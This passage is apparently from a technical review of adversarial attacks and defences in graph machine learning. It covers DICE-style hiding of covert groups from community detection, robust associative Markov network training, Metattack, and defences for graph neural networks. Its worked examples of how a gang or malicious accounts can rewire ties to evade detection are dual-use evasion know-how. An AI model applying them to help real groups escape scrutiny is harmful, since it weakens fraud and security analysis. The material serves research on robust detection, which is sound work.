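As of May 2025, no title on Vorobeychik's dblp list is about attacking or defending community detection. The list includes *Community Detection by Information Flow Simulation*, a 2018 preprint with Rajagopal Venkatesaramani, but that title is about detection itself.

The best-known simple attack is DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), from the 2016 paper by Waniek and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2018. With a budget of b changes, the group deletes d edges between its own members and adds b − d edges to outsiders. Many detection algorithms look for a division with high modularity, meaning that groups contain more internal edges than expected if edges were rewired at random. DICE makes the group stand out less by this measure.

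To measure success, Waniek and colleagues average two quantities. The first, which measures how widely the algorithm scatters the members, is

(communities containing members − 1) / ((all communities − 1) × most members in any one community).

The second is the share of outsiders whom the algorithm places in a community with at least one member, so it measures how well the members are mixed in with outsiders.

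For example, a network of twelve people might contain a gang of four. If the algorithm returns the gang as a separate community, both quantities are 0. If it returns three communities of four people, two with two gang members each and one with none, the scatter is (2 − 1)/(2 × 2) = 1/4. Four of the eight outsiders share a community with a gang member, so the other quantity is 1/2, and the average is 3/8. If the algorithm returns four communities, each with one gang member and two outsiders, the gang is perfectly hidden and scores 1.

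Waniek and colleagues tested DICE against seven detection algorithms on terrorist, social media and synthetic networks. Its success varied with the algorithm and was lowest against Infomap. The balance between deletions and additions made little difference, so the group trying to hide can favor whichever is easier. Deleting ties means giving up real connections that presumably serve a purpose, and adding them requires the consent of outsiders.

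### Letting people belong to several communities

Most of these algorithms put each person in exactly one community, so someone who joins a new group leaves the old one. In *Using Overlapping Methods to Counter Adversaries in Community Detection*, Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023) asked whether the analyst would do better with methods that allow several memberships.

In this setup, some nodes are already known to be interesting. The analyst divides the network into communities and examines those with the highest concentration of interesting nodes first. A target tries to be examined late by adding up to 50 edges to other nodes. This is again a Stackelberg game, in which the analyst first chooses one of six detection methods and the target then responds with whichever known attack works best against it.

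Louvain and Leiden, the two methods that allow each node only one community, did worst on all seven networks. One network has 207 members of Abu Sayyaf, a militant group in the Philippines, and links those who took part in the same kidnappings. The analyst had to examine 188 people on average before covering the target with Louvain, but only 35 with clique percolation, which builds overlapping communities from small sets of fully connected nodes.

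Hierarchical link clustering was the most consistent method, ranking among the best two on every network. It groups edges instead of nodes, so a person belongs to every group that contains one of their edges. Clique percolation did poorly on an email network, where the target was already far down the list before any attack.

Miller and colleagues found that, without an attack, single-membership methods did best on four of the seven networks. But link clustering, an overlapping method, did better than them once the probability of an attack exceeded about 6%, so an analyst with any serious suspicion of tampering should probably use it.

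Two features of the experiments favour this conclusion. Miller and colleagues assigned the interesting nodes themselves, making them three times as common in the target's group as elsewhere, and they did not let the target cut ties. Overlapping methods work because the target's old ties keep him in his old community, and an attacker using DICE could delete some of those ties. When Miller and colleagues also let the target add edges between his neighbours, he did considerably better against clique percolation and link clustering, but overlapping methods were still the analyst's best choice.

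### Attacks on neural community detection

More recent detection methods use graph neural networks. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents both an attack on these methods and a defence. The attacker can't see the analyst's model, so he trains his own and uses it to find which edge changes near the people he is hiding will scatter them most across the detected communities.

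The defender then edits the altered network without knowing where the attacker changed it. She adds edges between similar nodes and removes edges between dissimilar ones, assuming that attacks tend to do the opposite. The attacker moves first here, unlike in the link-prediction game, but he can anticipate how she will clean the data.

On a network of 5,304 co-authors, the scatter measure from the 2016 paper was 3.61% before any attack. DICE raised it to 4.23% and the new attack to 6.06%. The defence brought it back to 3.58%. But when the attacker planned for the defence, the measure still reached 4.54%, a little under two-fifths of the original increase. Niu and colleagues found the same pattern on five other networks. An attacker who expects cleaning chooses less conspicuous edges, so testing a defence against an attacker who doesn't expect it overstates how well the defence works.

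In *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026) extended DICE to change node features as well as edges. They found that a group is hardest to hide when it has few ties to the rest of the network, or when its members' features differ sharply from those of their neighbours. Changing features helped most in these cases. With the same budget, their method matched or beat ordinary DICE across synthetic networks and data from Facebook, Wikipedia and Bitcoin transactions, although the size of the advantage depended on the type of neural network.

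The alterations were also hard to detect. Networks with up to 15% of their edges changed still passed a standard test that compares the distribution of degrees before and after. Verifying edges would catch some of this tampering, but an analyst would also have to check what people had said about themselves.

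## Classifying nodes when connections have been added or removed

In a 2020 paper on collective classification, Zhou and Vorobeychik set out to protect the associative Markov network (AMN), a classifier that Taskar and colleagues introduced in 2004. Torkamani and Lowd had already made AMNs robust to changes in nodes' features, but left changes to edges as an open problem.

### How an associative Markov network labels nodes

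An AMN scores every possible labelling of the whole network and picks the one with the highest score. The score of a labelling y is

S(y) = Σ w(yᵢ) · xᵢ + Σ b(k).

The first sum runs over the nodes and multiplies each node's features xᵢ by weights that depend on its label yᵢ. The second sum adds a nonnegative bonus b(k) for each edge whose two ends share a label k, and nothing for other edges.

Suppose a malicious account's features contribute 0.2 to its score for "malicious" and 0.5 to its score for "benign". The account has two neighbours, both labelled malicious, and each edge between two accounts with the same label adds 0.2 to the score for that label. "Malicious" then scores 0.6 and "benign" 0.5, so the classifier labels the account correctly. The account can evade detection by dropping one of those neighbours, which lowers the "malicious" score to 0.4, or by keeping both and linking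 to one benign account, which raises the "benign" score to 0.7.

This example holds the neighbours' labels fixed, but the AMN assigns all the labels together, so one changed edge can also affect the labels of accounts further away. With two possible labels, a fast method finds the best labelling exactly.

### Training against the worst changes

Ordinary AMN training requires the correct labelling ŷ to outscore every other labelling by a margin. The margin is d(y, ŷ), the number of nodes on which the two labellings differ. Zhou and Vorobeychik keep this requirement but also let an attacker delete up to D⁻ edges. If e records which edges survive, the largest shortfall is

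ξ = max over y and e of [d(y, ŷ) + S(y, e) − S(ŷ, e)],

and training chooses the weights that minimise ½‖w‖² + Cξ. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets how much the shortfall matters.

In the example, the correct label scores 0.1 higher than the wrong one, but the margin should be 1, so the shortfall is 0.9. After the attacker deletes one edge, the wrong label scores 0.1 higher and the shortfall is 1.1. Robust training tries to reduce the shortfall after the attack, which encourages the model to rely less on edges that an attacker could remove.

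A second version also lets the attacker add up to D⁺ edges, but only between nodes whose true labels differ. Most pairs of nodes in a real network have no edge, so this restriction greatly reduces the number of edges the attacker could add. It does little to weaken the attack, since an extra edge between two nodes with the same label would usually help the classifier.

### From an integer problem to a quadratic program

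The attacker's problem is hard because every choice is binary. An edge adds a bonus to the score only if it remains after the attack and both its endpoints have the same label, so the score contains products of three binary variables. Training requires solving this problem for every set of weights considered.

Zhou and Vorobeychik first replace each product of three variables with a new variable z that can't exceed any of them. Since bonuses are never negative, the attacker raises z to the smallest of the three, which equals their product when all three are 0 or 1.

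They then allow fractions, so that a node can be 60% malicious and an edge 30% deleted. This gives a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. With fractions allowed, the attacker still has every real attack available, plus some impossible ones, so training may overestimate the danger but can't underestimate it.

The last step uses linear programming duality. Every linear program that maximises one quantity has a dual that minimises another and has the same optimal value. Replacing the attacker's maximisation with its dual leaves only minimisations, which can be combined into one convex quadratic program. A standard solver can then find the weights without simulating an attacker at each step.

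### How good the approximation is

An attack cannot delete 30% of an edge, so Zhou and Vorobeychik use randomised rounding to turn the fractional solution into one that either keeps or deletes each edge. In each round, they randomly draw a label, a decision to keep or delete, and a threshold between 0 and 1. Every unlabelled node takes the label if its fraction for that label reaches the threshold, and every undecided edge takes the decision by the same rule. The rounds continue until every node has a label and every edge has a decision. A node with a fraction of 0.6 for the malicious label is labelled malicious with probability 0.6.

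With K labels, the probability that an edge survives and both its ends receive label k is at least z/(K + 4). For two labels, the rounded attack therefore keeps at least a sixth of the relaxed attack's edge bonuses on average, and the average value of the rest of the objective is unchanged. A final step keeps the rounded labels and deletes the D⁻ edges whose removal helps the attacker most.

From this, Zhou and Vorobeychik derive a guarantee for training. The best value of the relaxed training problem exceeds the best value of the true one by at most

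(K + 3)C|E|ε / (K + 4),

where |E| is the number of edges and ε is the largest edge bonus in the truly optimal model.

The bound is loose. One of the test networks, made from Reuters news articles, has 862 nodes and 1,860 edges, which gives a bound of 1,550Cε when K = 2. A model whose weights are all zero achieves 862C, because its worst labelling gets every node wrong by the full margin of 1. Both optima lie between zero and 862C, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.56. Training on a random half of the nodes, as in the experiments, would keep roughly a quarter of the edges and raise this limit to about 1.1. The bound is large because it allows for an error of five-sixths of the largest bonus on every edge at once. There is no error if the linear program returns whole numbers.

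The proof also has a gap, because its final step assumes that every rounded attack is within the deletion budget, while rounding keeps deletions within budget only on average. This matters little for the guarantee, since a simpler argument that ignores the rounded attack's edge bonuses still gives C|E|ε, which is only a fifth larger when K = 2.

### Tests on documents and citations

The experiments used four networks with two labels each: Reuters, WebKB (877 university web pages), Cora (852 research papers) and CiteSeer (1,192 research papers). Zhou and Vorobeychik averaged accuracy over 20 random splits into training and test halves. They tuned the robust AMN against a simulated attacker who changed 10% of the edges, without using information about the real attacker's strength.

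Changing a small share of the edges made the ordinary AMN less accurate than a linear support vector machine, which ignores edges. The robust AMN lost accuracy much more slowly and stayed more accurate than the support vector machine even when the attacker changed a relatively large share. Attacks did more damage when Zhou and Vorobeychik gave the AMNs less informative features, which made the AMNs depend more on the edges.

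The edges in Cora and CiteSeer are real citations, but those in Reuters and WebKB link each document to the three with the most similar wording. An analyst could recompute those links from the text, so an attack that changes the links but not the text is rather artificial.

### An attack built for another model

By 2020, many researchers were using graph neural networks for node classification. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), each layer averages a node's representation with those of its neighbours, applies learned weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function. After two layers, a node's predicted label can depend on everything within two steps of it. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presented the first attack on GCN node classification. An attacker who could change a chosen node directly could make the network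 misclassify it even after seeing only 10% of the graph.

Zhou and Vorobeychik tested the robust AMN by applying Metattack, a 2019 attack by Zügner and Günnemann, to both the training and the test network. Metattack estimates how changing each possible edge before training would affect the trained model's errors, then makes the most damaging changes. The robust AMN's accuracy barely changed, while the GCN's fell badly. A GCN with adversarial training didn't withstand the attack either.

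Robustness modestly reduced the AMN's accuracy on unaltered data. The robust AMN was close to the GCN on WebKB and better on Reuters, where about 10% of edges join documents with different labels. When Zhou and Vorobeychik removed many such edges, the GCN improved and clearly outperformed the robust AMN on WebKB. They think network data is rarely that clean.

The comparison under Metattack is unfair to the GCN, because Metattack chose edge changes to exploit the GCN's weaknesses and the AMN faced the same changes. The result shows that an attacker who expects a GCN will do little harm to a robust AMN, but not how much harm he could do if he knew he was facing an AMN. However, the attack designed for AMNs also hurt the GCN considerably, which is some evidence against the view that the unfair comparison explains the AMN's advantage. Tests of the robust AMN against that attack are more informative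 about its robustness, although a better search might find more harmful attacks.

### When attackers know the defence

Later research on graph neural networks suggests that transferred attacks can overstate a defence's robustness. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) reviewed 49 defences and designed attacks specifically for seven of them. Robustness, measured as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget, was on average 40% lower under these attacks than under attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN. Almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. The robust AMN was not among the seven.

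Some defences were easy to defeat. One deletes edges between nodes whose features have little in common, so the attacker only has to add edges that pass this filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack. Another defence replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version meant to remove suspicious detail. Attacking this one took them three days, but changing 2% of the edges in the Cora-ML citation network then reduced accuracy to below 24%. These attackers knew everything about the model and the data, which few real attackers would.

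In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found stronger attacks with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of edge changes, keeps those that reduce accuracy most, combines them and introduces random variations. The algorithm doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it has to query the model many times. Accuracy fell about 11% further on average than under the best earlier attack. With a budget of about 5% of the edges touching the attacked nodes, many ordinary and defended models did worse than a neural network that ignores edges. A model that combines neighbours' features with a form of median instead of an average withstood the attacks until the budget reached at least 20%.

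Akhondzadeh and colleagues also avoid training a model on the full, unattacked network and then testing it on an attacked version, because the model could appear perfectly robust just by memorizing the original edges. Zhou and Vorobeychik's main tests avoid this problem by using separate networks for training and testing.

Defences did better in a large benchmark. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight defences. Its co-author Murat Kantarcioglu wrote the 2018 textbook with Vorobeychik. With one changed edge per target, the best defence on three citation networks was GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. It kept the average misclassification rate to 5–6%. But on a network where most edges join nodes with different labels, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so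 the attacks had no effect and the classifier had no connections to use.

The benchmark deliberately excludes attacks designed to get around a particular defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues had found that deleting edges was especially effective against GNNGuard, probably because a filter can discard false edges but can't restore missing ones. So the good results may hold only against attackers who don't know which defence is being used.

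Ngo and colleagues also found that many attacks look stronger than they are. A simple method that picks edges by nodes' degrees and features, without using a model, was the most effective attack in 19 of 45 settings where the attacker altered a defended model's input after training. Earlier tests had included too few well-connected nodes, which were hard to attack even without a defence.

Researchers have begun to test new defences against informed attackers. *RGDM* (2026), which adds synthetic structure to the network before training, still improved robustness when an attacker altered the resulting network with a budget equal to 25% of the original edges, though the paper claims this only for the attacks and budget it tested. *GPromptShield* (2026) argues that many earlier defences failed because they relied on fixed properties of false edges, which an attacker can learn to avoid. A guarantee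 against every attack within a budget would establish robustness at that budget, but the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes such guarantees as still limited.

### Cleaning a network without labels

Vorobeychik returned to structural attacks in a preprint with Zhou, *Homophily-Driven Sanitation View for Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Zhu, Ai and colleagues, 2023). The preprint presents a defense for models that learn without labels. In graph contrastive learning, a neural network takes two altered copies of the same graph as input. It learns to give each node similar representations in both copies, and different nodes dissimilar ones. An analyst can later train a simple classifier on these representations.

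They first looked at what attacks change. On Cora, with a budget of 20% of the edges, Metattack made 1,013 changes, 914 of which added an edge between nodes with different labels. An attack designed for contrastive learning added 912 such edges. Both attacks reduce homophily, the tendency of edges to connect similar nodes.

Their method, GCHS, is designed to restore it. Each edge has its own deletion probability, which the model learns together with the node representations. The model has no labels, so it measures similarity by the nodes' features and is penalized for keeping edges between dissimilar nodes. It is also trained to keep the cleaned copy of the graph consistent with a second copy that has edges dropped at random. The table compares GCHS's classification accuracy on Cora under Metattack with that of the best of seven other contrastive methods at each attack level.

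| Edges changed | GCHS | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| 5% | 78.8% | 75.7% |
| 10% | 75.9% | 71.9% |
| 15% | 71.9% | 64.7% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 57.3% |

GCHS lowered accuracy by about three points when nobody had tampered with the network and raised it by more than eleven under the heaviest attack. The attack designed for contrastive learning did less damage, and at 20% GCHS raised accuracy by only about two points. On WikiCS, a much larger network, GCHS beat the alternatives under Metattack, but its accuracy still fell from 78.0% to 36.5%.

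Neither attack was designed to get around the cleaning. An attacker who knew about it could add edges between nodes with similar features but different labels, which is how Mujkanovic and colleagues defeated the simple feature filter. Zhu and colleagues don't test whether learning the deletions jointly makes this attack harder.

### Attacks on node features

Cleaning edges doesn't help if the attacker changes the features. According to *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), most defences for graph neural networks deal with structural attacks, and progress against feature attacks has been limited.

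Xu, Lanier, Vorobeychik and colleagues argue in the 2024 preprint *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks* that node features are often easier to attack than connections. Social media users control what they write and can fake their location, but they usually can't edit the platform's record of who is connected to whom.

Their decision-time attack uses projected gradient descent on the best-connected nodes. It repeatedly moves a node's feature vector in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds a limit ε. They tested it on a network built from HellaSwag, a collection of short texts, by linking texts with similar vectors. When ε limited the Euclidean length of the change, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 83.3% at ε = 0.1 and to 30.3% at ε = 0.6.

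They also tried two ways of poisoning the training data. One moves every node's features a fraction λ of the way towards the average. On Cora, accuracy stayed around 88–92% up to λ = 0.9, then dropped to 31% at 0.92. Moderate shrinking preserves the relative differences between nodes, so a model can probably still learn from them. The other reverses the aim of contrastive learning by making the nodes' vectors similar to each other and unlike the originals. It reduced a GCN's accuracy on CiteSeer from 65.3% to 30.8%.

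These numbers may be unreliable, because two tables give different accuracies, 1.0% and 76.1%, for the same Euclidean limit of 0.1 on Cora. The clean results for a GCN on Cora are also identical to those for a different model on HellaSwag, which looks like a copying error. The paper's general finding that feature changes can do serious damage is plausible, but its comparisons between attacks are less reliable.

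The attacks are also hard to carry out in practice because they change the vectors that represent a text, while a user can only change the text itself. Xu and colleagues leave finding words that produce the altered vectors to future work.
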